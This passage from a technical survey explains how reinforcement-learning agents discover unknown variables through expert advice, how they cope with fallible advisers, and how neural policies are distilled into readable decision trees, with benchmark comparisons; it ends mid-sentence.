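Innes and colleagues make some simplifying assumptions. The agent's first list of variables is incomplete, but everything on it is real. The agent sees the value of every variable it knows about, but when it discovers a new one, it cannot see that variable's values from earlier seasons. The expert knows the true problem and always tells the truth about it, but does not know what the agent believes. The two exchange formulas instead of English sentences, and once the agent has heard a new term, it can recognise what the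 term refers to. This last assumption means the agent does not have to learn what an infected plant looks like, which is difficult.

### Evidence as a test that the model must pass

Everything the agent sees or hears rules out some possible decision problems. Suppose the agent observes $b$, takes action $a$, sees outcome $o$ and receives reward $r$. Then the true problem must contain at least one complete state of the world that fits all of this:

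$$\exists s\,\big[(s \rightarrow b \wedge a \wedge o)\ \wedge\ R_{+}(s) = r\big],$$

where $R_{+}$ is the true reward function. The agent adds this formula to a growing list and requires its model to satisfy every formula on the list. Logicians call such a test *model checking*. The formulas are about what can happen, however rarely. The agent learns how often things happen separately, by counting.

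The test can show the agent that its model is too small. Suppose it thinks that only yield and protein matter, and two harvests with the same yield and the same protein bring rewards of 80 and 40. No reward function over those two variables can produce both numbers. The agent therefore asks the expert what else it cares about, and the expert might answer "bad publicity". (A person would rarely need to ask this, but the agent receives its reward as a bare number and may not know what determines it.)

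The agent also asks for help when it knows about a variable but can find no plausible effect for it, because every variable in the network has to influence the reward somehow. For example, if the agent finds no reasonable way to connect temperature to anything else using the data, it asks the expert what temperature affects. The expert might answer that it affects the risk of weeds.

### One piece of advice, two readings

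When the agent has been doing badly, the expert may tell it that a different action would have been better. This advice can be hard to interpret. For example, fungicide may have been better only because the season was hot, and the agent may not know about temperature.

The expert could describe the whole situation, but that might take a dozen terms the agent has never heard. Innes and colleagues allow only one new term per message, partly because a human teacher would not list everything at once and partly because the number of possible model structures grows so quickly with each added variable. The expert could mention only the variables the agent already knows, but then the advice might be false, since fungicide is not the better choice in every season with this soil and this rainfall. So the expert uses a deliberately vague phrase, $w$, which means "in the circumstances at the time":

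$$EU(\text{treat} \mid w) > EU(\text{don't treat} \mid w).$$

The agent can take two things from this message. The first is its *literal content*, which is that treating exists as an action and is the better choice in at least one possible state with this soil and this rainfall. (In the 2018 version, the formula is slightly different: treating can lead to a higher reward than the agent has just received.) Nothing the agent discovers later can make the literal content false.

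The second is a *default reading*, in which $w$ refers only to what the agent itself observed. On this reading, treating is better whenever the soil and rainfall match this season's. This is a reasonable guess, and the 2019 agent acts on it, but it may be wrong.

Suppose the first message came in a hot season, when treating was better by 22, as in the earlier barley calculation. The next season has the same soil and rainfall but is cool, with an infection risk of 5%. The agent treats the crop again, which loses 6.8 on average, and the expert says that not treating would have been better. Under the default reading, the two messages contradict each other. The expert never makes mistakes, so the agent can conclude that the two seasons differed in some way it cannot see.

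The agent then asks the expert what was different. The expert may answer "the temperature", and the agent adds temperature to its model. It drops its default interpretations of the earlier advice and keeps only the advice's literal content. The 2018 agent also stops comparing new advice with old after such a discovery, because it would have to guess what the temperature had been in each earlier season.

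The agent could instead have invented a hidden variable to account for the conflict. Innes and Lascarides discuss an existing method that does this with an unlimited number of hidden states. They object that hidden states have no explicit meaning, so the agent would find it hard to justify its decisions to a user or ask an expert a useful question. For example, a farmer would learn nothing from the explanation "because hidden state 14 was active" but could understand "because it was hot".

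### Adding a variable without starting again

When the agent discovers a new variable such as temperature, it may already have recorded 200 harvests without recording the temperature in any of them. It could try to reconstruct the missing values, but this would take repeated, computationally intensive passes through its whole history. It could instead use only the harvests after the discovery to judge models that include temperature, but a learner that compares models on different amounts of data tends to favour the model judged on less data.

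Innes and colleagues throw away the old counts and keep the conclusions the agent had drawn from them. The first step concerns the graph. For each variable $X$, the agent has a probability for every plausible set of parents $\Pi$. When a new variable $Z$ arrives, the agent moves a small share $\rho$ of each probability to the same set with $Z$ added:

$$\Pr{}_{\text{new}}(\Pi) \propto (1-\rho)\,\Pr{}_{\text{old}}(\Pi), \qquad \Pr{}_{\text{new}}(\Pi \cup \{Z\}) \propto \rho\,\Pr{}_{\text{old}}(\Pi).$$

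In the experiments, $\rho$ is 0.1. If the agent gave an 80% probability to yield depending on grain and fertiliser alone, it now gives that 72%, and gives 8% to yield depending on grain, fertiliser and temperature. Parent sets that looked implausible before still do, so the agent does not have to search them again.

In the second step, the agent converts the old probability estimates in its tables into a small number of imaginary observations, 20 in the 2018 experiments. Suppose that 60% of its 200 harvests were good and that it treats the quality of a harvest as independent of everything else. It then acts as if it had seen 12 good harvests and 8 bad ones. If the next ten harvests are all bad, its estimate falls to $12/30$, or 40%. The estimate would be 57% if the agent still counted all 200 harvests, and about 5% if it had started afresh.

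The 2018 version starts tables that involve the new variable from even odds. The 2019 version carries the old estimates into those tables as well. It also leaves the estimated value of each state unchanged, in effect assuming that the new variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise.

Finally, the agent looks for the most probable graph that has no cycles, contains every causal link the expert has stated and connects every variable to the reward.

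### The 2018 experiments

Innes and colleagues generated ten random decision problems. Each had 21 yes-or-no variables: seven actions, seven facts observable in advance and seven outcomes. Each problem therefore had more than 2 million possible states. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The agent started with knowledge of one action and one outcome, and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, each either a trial or a message from the expert. It acted at random in 30% of its trials. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each kind of agent and averaged the results.

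The main measure was *policy error*, which is how much less reward per decision the agent's preferred policy yields, on average, than the best possible policy. The table shows the final error on the problem where the standard agent did best and the one where it did worst.

| Agent | Easiest problem | Hardest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Standard agent | 0.34 | 0.97 |
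| Standard agent with a quick-to-correct expert | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| Forgets its old estimates at each discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Has no preference for simple models | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| Never revises its list of variables or its graph | 1.85 | 3.05 |

The standard agent ended up much closer to the best policy than the agent that never revised its model. But that agent is easy to beat because it knows only one of the seven actions. The gap in total reward was also small. On the easiest problem, the standard agent collected 70,043 points over the whole run and the agent that never revised collected 69,541, less than 1% fewer. The gap is probably small largely because the standard agent uses turns for messages and acts on poor estimates early on. Its better final policy would matter more over a longer run.

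Keeping old conclusions clearly improved the final policy, though not the total reward. The agent that kept them also discovered more variables, ending with an average of 19 instead of 17.

In practice, the agents needed a preference for simple models. Without one, 70% to 100% of the simulations, depending on the problem, ran out of time or memory. Starting with a small model also saved computing time. The agent that knew all 21 variables from the start took about seven times as long as the standard agent, because it had to consider many more possible graphs before it had any data to rule them out.

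The most surprising result is that the agent's total reward on the easiest problem fell by 30%, to 48,726, when the expert corrected it quickly, although its policy improved faster at first. The standard expert gave unprompted advice only if more than 50 steps had passed since the last advice and more than 90% of the agent's actions in that time had been worse than the best available. The quick-to-correct expert gave advice after almost any mistake, with a gap of only two steps, and sent up to 15 times as many messages.

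Much of that loss comes from the experiment's rule that every message replaced a trial, so the agent earned nothing on that turn and learned nothing from acting. An average turn earned about 23 points, so the missing reward corresponds to roughly 900 lost turns. Advice that arrived while the agent kept working would not have used up these turns. The final policy was also somewhat worse, significantly so on the easiest problem, and the agent had fewer trials from which to estimate its probabilities.

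Innes and colleagues also tested the agent on a barley problem they had designed, in which the best policy depends on variables missing from the agent's first model. The agent came close to the best policy, while an agent that never revised its model soon stopped improving.

The published graph, from one randomly chosen run, is a useful check on the agent's reasons. The agent had never discovered weeds or infestation, so it linked the number of insects directly to yield, which is coarser but sensible. Other links were wrong. The agent had concluded that protein affects nitrogen, when nitrogen affects protein, and that rainfall affects local concern, when it doesn't.

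So an agent can choose well and still give reasons that are faithful to its model but false. Innes and colleagues did not score how close the learned graphs came to the true ones, because many graphs lead to the same best policy. That makes sense if the goal is good decisions, but it leaves open how often the agent's stated causes would be correct.

### Longer tasks and a missing umbrella

In the 2019 version, the agent's actions also affect its later situations, so the model is a factored Markov decision process. The agent stores its probabilities and rewards in storage trees, described in an earlier section. The expert gives advice if enough time has passed since the last advice, if a better action was available, and if the agent's recent results fall short of the best policy by more than a tolerance $\beta$ (or if the agent seems unable to finish the task).

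Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average shortfall eventually settles at or below $\beta$, whatever the agent knew at the start. In outline, the argument is that the expert keeps giving advice while the agent does worse than the expert tolerates. If the best policy needs an action the agent doesn't know about, the expert will eventually mention it. If two situations look the same to the agent but call for different actions, the expert's advice about them will eventually conflict, and the agent will ask what was different. Each discovery reduces the finite number of things the agent doesn't know.

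The proof requires that the best policy always eventually finishes the task, that every variable matters to the best action in at least one situation, and that the expert is never wrong. The theorem sets no limit on how long the process takes.

The first test problem, Coffee-Robot, has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, which makes 256 state-action pairs. A robot has to buy coffee at a café and bring it to its owner, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. Its starting model covers only how to move and whether the owner has coffee. In the second problem, Factory, which has 774,144 state-action pairs, the agent shapes, paints and connects two parts to make products of the quality that customers want. In its starting model, its only job is to connect the parts.

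In both problems, the agent reached the best policy, and did so faster than a version that discarded its estimates at every discovery. The results are averages over 50 runs for Coffee-Robot and 20 for Factory.

In Coffee-Robot, a more tolerant expert, with $\beta$ set to 0.5 instead of 0.1, failed to tell the robot that it could pick up an umbrella. The robot had learned to deliver coffee well enough to satisfy the expert, so the expert stopped giving advice. The omission hardly affected the total reward, because staying dry was worth little.

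A gap in the actions the robot knows about would affect its explanations much more than its reward. If the owner asked why it had come back wet, the robot could compare only the actions it knew about, and its choice would look fine among those. The explanation would be faithful but would omit the alternative the owner had in mind. The expert's tolerance was based on lost reward, so it doesn't rule out gaps that lose the robot little reward but matter to the person asking.

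### Noticing a gap without an expert

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that must deal with the unknown on its own. When an action takes the agent to a state it did not know existed, it gives that state the average of the values it has learned for familiar states and continues learning from there. The 2019 agent similarly starts by assuming that a new factor makes no difference. But an expert's answer gives the 2019 agent a named variable that it can use in an explanation, whereas the new state comes without a description.

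The barley agent does not suspect that anything is missing until some evidence fails to fit. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a theoretical work on how people revise causal beliefs, describes an agent that recognizes that its beliefs may be incomplete. It cannot say what it might discover, so it cannot calculate the value of a discovery in the usual way. The theory instead gives it a separate number for how much it values learning something unforeseeable. It will choose a low-reward action that may reveal something new only if higher-reward actions are unavailable.

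### The case for adding a readable model to deep learning

Innes and colleagues present their method as a complement to deep reinforcement learning, arguing that a neural network alone is not enough. The major successes of deep reinforcement learning had involved a fixed set of states and actions and typically millions of trials. Experts express their knowledge in statements such as "X causes Y" or "if C is true, then X is better than Y", and Innes and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem to adjust a network's weights to satisfy such a statement. They also argue that a deep network cannot explain why it recommended one action over another. A readable model makes such explanations easier, and the agent can check an expert's message against it.

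The experiments show that an agent with an explicit model can use an expert's statements to make better decisions. But neither paper includes a neural network for comparison, so we don't know how many trials a deep reinforcement learning agent would have needed on the same problems. The experiments also didn't ask the agents for explanations or show any to people, so the claim about explanation rests only on how the model is built.

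The argument about expert statements is also dated. According to *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), researchers have since used spoken or written feedback to change robots' goals, actions and policies. This doesn't settle the original point, because a policy changed in response to a sentence may still not satisfy that sentence. An agent with an explicit model can test whether the policy satisfies it.

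The explicit agents are also limited because they cannot interpret raw images and rely on variables already labelled as "high temperature" or "fungus". A neural network could supply those labels from camera images and leave the choice of action to the decision model, but neither paper builds such a system.

### An expert who can be wrong

Both agents depend on an expert who never makes mistakes. If the expert states that one variable affects another, the 2018 agent assigns zero probability to every parent set that leaves out the link. No later evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the agent could never recover from even one false statement. Innes and colleagues recognise that real teachers make mistakes and leave the problem to future work.

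The standard remedy is Bayes' rule, which treats the message as evidence whose strength depends on how reliable the expert is. We can extend the barley example to show this, again with invented numbers. Suppose that one field in five is at high risk, with a 50% chance of infection if the farmer doesn't treat it. The rest have a 5% chance. The farmer cannot tell the two kinds of field apart, so the overall risk is

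$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14 .$$

This is just below the threshold of about 0.156 above which treatment pays, so the farmer should leave the crop alone. Now an expert inspects the field and says "treat". The expert says this for 90% of high-risk fields but also, by mistake, for 20% of low-risk ones. The probability that the field is at high risk becomes

$$\Pr(\text{high} \mid \text{“treat”}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.34} \approx 0.53 .$$

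The risk of infection rises to about 0.29. Treating, which would have lost 1.0 on average, now gains 8.4, so the farmer should treat.

The farmer can say exactly how much this decision depends on the expert. The advice raised the risk from 14% to 29%, but it would not have changed the decision if the expert said "treat" for more than about 73% of low-risk fields. There is still a 47% chance that the field is at low risk and the advice is wrong. An agent that took the advice as certain would choose the same action but expect to gain 22 instead of 8.4, and its explanation would overstate the case for treating.

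Consulting the expert is still worthwhile. The expert recommends treatment 34% of the time, and following that recommendation gains the farmer 8.4 on average, so a consultation is worth about 2.9 before any fee. Consulting a perfect expert would be worth 4.4.

Suppose the farmer doesn't know whether the adviser is the expert above or a fungicide salesman who says "treat" every time, and considers the two equally likely. A first "treat" now raises the probability of high risk only to 0.28, barely enough to justify treatment. It also lowers the probability that the adviser is the expert from 50% to 25%, because a salesman was more likely to say it. If the adviser then recommends treating a second, unrelated field before the first harvest is in, the advice falls just short of justifying treatment, because the farmer now has less reason to trust the adviser.

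Expert mistakes also weaken the method for finding missing variables. With a perfect expert, two conflicting pieces of advice prove that the agent is unaware of something. Suppose instead that each message has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the agent starts with a 10% belief that an unknown variable matters. If one does, two similar-looking seasons would call for different actions half the time. A conflict then raises the agent's belief to about 37%, so a mistake by the expert is the more likely explanation. The agent should still ask what was different. If an honest expert thinks it over and answers "nothing", one of the two pieces of advice must have been wrong.

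### Learning from an expert's results

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives no messages from an expert and sees only the expert's results, not its actions. For example, a farmer might see a successful neighbour's harvests but not what the neighbour had sprayed.

The learner considers many possible worlds and asks how likely the expert's results would be in each one if the expert had taken the best action there. Its goal is to find the best action, $A^*$, so it measures the value of some data $D$ by how much the data should reduce its uncertainty about $A^*$:

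$$I(A^*; D) = H(A^*) - H(A^* \mid D),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected reward the learner loses, compared with always taking the best action, over $T$ rounds. The bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{T\,\big(H(A^*) - I(A^*; D)\big)} ,$$

so it falls as the expert's data become more informative.

Even a perfect expert's results can be useless to the learner. If the best treatment produces the same kind of harvest whichever treatment it is, the farmer cannot learn what to spray from a neighbour's good harvest. In simulations with 500 possible worlds of this kind, the expert's data did not help. When the worlds differed slightly, 2,000 of the expert's results were enough to bring the learner's losses close to zero from the start. In the most favourable case, where the best action in the true world always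 gave the same result, five were enough.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues then simulated an expert who took the best action only half the time and otherwise chose at random. In worlds where a good expert's results would have been informative, a learner that trusted this expert completely kept losing reward. A learner that also estimated how the expert behaved worked out that the expert was unreliable and relied on its own experience. According to the theory, if a hostile expert mixes in enough misleading results, the learner can become more and more certain of the wrong world as data accumulate.

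These problems have no changing states, the expert cannot invent results or change its behaviour over time, and the learner and expert do not exchange explanations. But the simulations show that the learner, as in the salesman example, needs to keep a belief about the source as well as about the world.

### Corrections that start from the agent's own explanation

In the barley simulations, the expert reacts to what the agent does. An expert who could also see the agent's reasons might correct those reasons directly. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) applies this idea to an agent that learns what to value from an expert's ranked demonstrations.

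In one example, a self-driving car learns from demonstrations in which the driver stops for pedestrians, some of whom are walking dogs, but no dog appears alone. The car might have learned to stop for pedestrians only, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for anything on the road, including leaves. All of these rules fit the demonstrations, but a car that learned the wrong one could kill a dog that is on the road alone.

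So the expert picks a few important situations and asks the agent to explain its reward in each by stating how much each feature contributed to it. If the explanation gives little weight to the dog, the expert rejects it. The agent then offers explanations from other reward functions that also fit the demonstrations, and the expert chooses the one closest to what they intended. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and repeats the process until the expert accepts its explanations.

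Mahmud and colleagues report that this worked in five test domains, whereas extra demonstrations did not reliably improve the learned reward. The method assumes that the expert can tell a good explanation from a bad one and picks the right situations to ask about. The agent's explanations cover only what it values, not what it expects its actions to cause.

Research on dialogue with robots brings this idea closer to ordinary conversation. In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023), a robot learning to wipe objects starts without knowing the words "gently" or "almonds", or the concepts behind them. If it wipes some almonds quickly and firmly, the teacher says "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly". By comparing the correction with what it has just done, the robot can work out that the objects were almonds, that it wiped them the wrong way, and what these words might refer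 to. Working this out is part of the problem that the barley agent avoids by recognising every new term at once.

In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026), a robot builds toy vehicles, and the teacher can tell from its mistakes what kind of knowledge it lacks. If it asks whether there is a dumper on the table, the teacher needs to show it one. If it says "I meant to join this quad cabin" while holding something else, the teacher can correct the name of the part. If the parts fit together but don't belong together, the teacher explains the rule. By saying what it intended, the robot helps the teacher choose the right correction.

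All of these methods depend on the teacher being right. *Knowing When to Yield* describes a text-based agent that adds its own observations directly to its beliefs but treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until its other beliefs imply or contradict the correction, or until it has checked for itself. A barley farmer could do the same by inspecting the leaves before acting on a neighbour's warning.

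## Benchmark experiments: what readable policies cost in performance

Neither barley paper compared its agent with a neural network, but other researchers have compared readable policies with networks on standard test problems. Their results are relevant to the claim in DARPA's 2016 call that performance and explainability are inherently in tension.

The experiments often use classic control, MuJoCo and Atari tasks. Classic control tasks are small physics problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where a few numbers describe the state. In MuJoCo tasks, named after a physics simulator, a simulated robot learns to run or walk by controlling its joints. Atari tasks are old video games in which the agent receives either the screen image or a list of the objects on the screen and their positions.

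### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

The simplest way to copy a trained network is to record it playing and fit a decision tree to the recorded states and actions. This often fails because a good network keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recording contains few examples of a leaning pole. The tree soon makes a small mistake, the pole leans, and the tree has no examples of what to do next. An older method called DAGGER solves this by letting the tree play and labelling the states it reaches with the network's choices.

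Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a way to concentrate on the states where mistakes are expensive. Their method, VIPER, treats the network as a teacher and the tree as its student:

1. Record the teacher playing, and store each state with the action the teacher took.
2. Give each state $s$ a weight equal to the reward that the worst action there would lose,
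$$w(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{*}(s,a),$$
where $V^{*}$ and $Q^{*}$ are the teacher's value estimates. Then draw a training set in which heavier states appear more often.
3. Fit a decision tree to this training set with a standard algorithm.
4. Let the tree play. Label every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, add these examples to the collection, and go back to step 2.
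5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

A wrong push loses almost no reward while the pole is upright, because there is time to recover, so the weight is close to zero. The weight is large when the pole is about to fall, because a wrong push then loses all the reward that would have followed.

Bastani and colleagues give an artificial problem in which the student that disagrees least with the teacher is the wrong one to pick. The agent moves along a corridor. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every state it visits except one, where it should have turned off the corridor, and it earns no reward. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum reward.

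On the Atari game Pong, the weighting made the trees much smaller. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect.

| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with a single test earned a perfect score at balancing the pole. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

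Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. In a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A program that searches for counterexamples then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They added one test at the top of the tree to fix this, and the program proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses from the starting positions they considered. The original network did not make this mistake, but they could not know whether it made others.

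### Learning a tree without copying a network

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that small trees perform poorly when the teacher they imitate uses a strategy they cannot copy. For example, a teacher network might balance the pole with constant fine corrections when a simpler strategy that fits into a small tree would have worked just as well. A student that only imitates the teacher may never find the simpler strategy.

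*Iterative Bounding MDPs* changes the problem so that every solution is a decision tree. The agent starts with only the widest possible range for each state variable, instead of its exact value. For a small penalty, it can test whether a variable is above some value, which narrows the range. After enough tests, it takes an ordinary action, and the testing starts again. The tests are the forks of the tree and the ordinary actions are its leaves. A neural network can learn the policy, and the researcher then extracts the tree from it.

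Vos and Verwer, in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), search for the best tree of a given size. They argue that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAGGER's, still don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance. An exact search requires known transition probabilities and a problem small enough to solve, so it is mainly useful for measuring how far other methods fall short of the optimum.

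Another approach is to train the tree like a network, by many small adjustments. This is difficult because a test such as "is the angle above 2 degrees?" switches abruptly between yes and no. Many methods therefore train a soft tree, in which each fork sends a state partly left and partly right, and then convert it into an ordinary tree, which can change the policy and lower its score. SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, avoids the conversion by adjusting the ordinary tree directly. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), it earned significantly more reward than other tree-learning methods on several control tasks. Its trees could have up to 255 nodes but averaged 50.5 after pruning.

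Copying is still more common. Saulières lists 17 papers that fit a tree to a trained policy and 10 that learn one directly.

### Recent scores

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of this kind in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They copied publicly available networks into about 40,000 simpler policies: decision trees, linear formulas, trees that test weighted sums of variables, and very small neural networks. The copies almost always matched the original networks' performance on the classic control tasks, but on average did not match it on the MuJoCo robots or the Atari games.

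No type of policy was best in every environment. The best combination of score and simplicity came from a small network on lunar lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and from a tree on Pong. None of the policies tested solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state is described by 180 numbers. However, the trees were small, and only 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, compared with about 35,000 for classic control, so a larger tree might do better on Seaquest.

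In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table compares the trees' average scores with those of the networks they copied. Higher scores are better, even when negative.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 94 |
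| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree scored close to the network on most tasks, but it reached only 56% of the network's score on the half-cheetah and 46% on the two-legged walker. The tree beat the network on lunar lander, but this win is less impressive because the network had not reached 200, the usual threshold for solving that task.

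The half-cheetah numbers also show how much these comparisons depend on the teacher. The 2018 tree reached 96% of its network's score and the 2026 tree only 56%, yet the 2026 tree scored about 1,000 points more with far fewer nodes. The network it copied was simply much better. (The two studies may not have used identical versions of the task.)

Ringer and Tokic then pruned their trees. Their best method counts how often the policy uses each node, removes a batch of the least used ones, and plays the game again. If the score falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries smaller ones. It has to replay the game because a rarely used node may be crucial, like the states VIPER weights heavily.

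On continuous lunar lander, the tree scored 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126 and 206.4 with 32. The 32-leaf tree kept more than three quarters of the network's performance and outscored the 126-leaf tree. Scores varied a lot between games, so the exact order of these trees is uncertain, but most of the 1,024 leaves were clearly unnecessary for a reasonable landing.

Trees look most practical in applications with few variables. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) applies them to home heating, where energy companies hesitate to use neural networks they cannot explain to customers. The simulated controller receives the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. It then sets the heating to one of five power levels to keep the house warm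 without spending too much on electricity.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues copied a deep Q-network into trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. Earlier soft trees were full, with every branch equally deep, but the researchers added each new test at the leaf whose output differed most from the network's. With enough tests, these uneven trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size. The evaluation covered only one simulated building over 14 days.

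### Why some trees get so large

Suppose the best rule in a simple ball game is to move the paddle right if the ball is to the right of it, and left otherwise. An ordinary decision tree compares one variable at a time with a fixed number, so it cannot directly compare the ball's position with the paddle's. It can only approximate the rule by dividing the screen into strips and comparing the ball's position with the middle of whichever strip the paddle is in. If every combination of positions is equally likely, the tree needs 25 strips, and 49 tests in total, to get the error rate down to 1%.

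But adding the distance between ball and paddle as a variable lets a single test express the rule exactly, which shrinks the tree from 99 nodes to 3 without changing the policy.

A test on a weighted sum of variables would also work. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier method from Kohler's group that used such tests, and reports that the resulting programs matched the networks they copied and that people could edit them. Unlike a sum of two positions, however, a sum of 17 joint measurements is not easy to understand.

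Running robots probably need large trees for a similar reason. The right force at each joint depends on many angles and speeds together and changes smoothly with them. A tree in which each leaf gives one fixed action needs many leaves to approximate smooth motion.

### Does counting nodes measure understanding?

VIPER's decision tree for Pong, which plays perfectly, has 384 tests and 385 leaves, too many for anyone to keep in mind. But the tree is at most 16 levels deep, so tracing a single move takes no more than 16 comparisons. It can therefore explain one action with a manageable rule, even though it is useless as a description of the whole policy.

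Kohler and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on node counts, because a reader does not visit every node to find one action. They rewrite each policy as a plain Python program without loops. They use the time the program takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the program's size to estimate the effort of reading all of it. Trees do better than networks on the first measure, but a small network can beat a tree on the second.

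These measures are still about computers. A processor multiplies by 30.830 almost as easily as it compares two numbers, and a person doesn't. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for mountain car, a task in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. With $x$ for the car's position and $v$ for its velocity, the policy computes one score for each action and takes the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
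\text{push left:} \quad & 0.969\,x - 30.830\,v + 0.575 \\
\text{don't push:} \quad & -0.205\,x + 22.592\,v - 0.630 \\
\text{push right:} \quad & -0.763\,x + 8.237\,v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

Anyone with a calculator can reproduce every decision, but few people would see from the formulas what the policy does. Near the bottom of the valley, where $x$ is about −0.5, it roughly pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling. It pushes left if the car is rolling left faster than a crawl, and otherwise it usually pushes right.

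That sentence is much easier to understand than the formulas, and counting nodes or bytes would not have revealed it. But it leaves out why the rule works. Pushing with the motion makes each swing higher until the car gets out, and explaining that requires a model of the hill.

Ringer and Tokic likewise admit that their count of leaves is only a proxy for readability, since a larger tree with clear variables may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure variables. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they can use such trees.

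### Atari games and the problem of naming things

Atari agents commonly receive greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has almost 17,000 digits. A decision tree could test individual pixels, but "because pixel 3,412 was brighter than 120" would not be a useful explanation of an action.

Researchers therefore give their trees information about objects instead of images. In the VIPER experiment, the network played Pong from images, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle. Kohler and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that supplies a list of objects. In both cases, the objects had already been located for the tree.

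Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, use a neural network to compress each image into 16 numbers, which they call features. They then compute how much each feature contributed to the trained policy's choice in each state, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They group the states by these contributions into one cluster per action, and pick a state on the border between each pair of clusters. They label each border state with the action the trained policy takes there, and fit a decision tree to the labeled states.

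The maze game Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the tree learns from only 36 border states. Road Runner has 18 actions, which give 153 border states. Even with so few states, some of the trees scored slightly higher than the networks they came from, and others slightly lower.

One path through a Ms. Pac-Man tree selects action 7 when feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. The path is short, but nobody knows what the features mean. Qian and Zhao acknowledge this and suggest that a model trained on both images and text might supply meaningful features.

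They also measured *fidelity*, the share of states in which the readable policy chose the same action as the original. One Road Runner tree had a fidelity of only 54.7% but still outscored the network, while a formula for Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9% and played badly. As in the corridor problem, some disagreements don't matter, but a few can ruin the score.

The Road Runner tree's low fidelity doesn't matter if the tree itself plays the game. But even if the tree scores well, it is a poor explanation of the network, because it picks a different action from the network almost half the time.

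### A graph that plays Breakout

All of these policies offer rule explanations at best. The agent in *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) also stores what happened after each choice. It plays Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

A hand-written program finds the horizontal positions of the ball and the paddle. The agent records its experience in a graph, where each link leads from two successive states to the state that followed them. Each link also stores how often that transition occurred and a utility, which is a running score. Destroying a brick raises the utility of every link used since the last success or failure, and losing a life lowers it. To act, the agent looks in the graph for the current situation, or one that is similar enough, and repeats the action on the link with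 the highest utility. If it finds nothing suitable, it acts at random.

An observer can look up the past experience behind an action, what followed it, and how the alternatives scored. That is close to a consequence explanation. The utilities are crude, though, because every action before a success receives the same credit, even those that had nothing to do with it.

The results depended heavily on luck. When the agent learned from scratch, most early runs averaged 15 to 60 points over 1,000 games, while a few passed 400. In a more systematic test with 30 random starting points, the averages ranged from 3 to 30. An expert human player averages 31, and the maximum score is 864.

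In a longer run with a favourable start, the agent averaged 196 points after 41 million frames. Kolonin compares this with 168 for an early deep Q-network after 50 million frames. But MuZero, a later DeepMind program that plans with a model hidden in its network's weights, reached the maximum of 864. Kolonin concedes that the hand-written program for finding the ball and paddle may give his agent an unfair advantage over networks that learn from pixels.

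The agent could not learn the game from scratch with one frame of context instead of two, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. A person had to decide that two frames were enough and that the ball and the paddle were what mattered.

### Why explicit models are hard to scale

A learner that wants a causal graph has a very large number of candidates to choose from. Two variables allow three graphs without cycles: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. The number $G(n)$ for $n$ variables follows from

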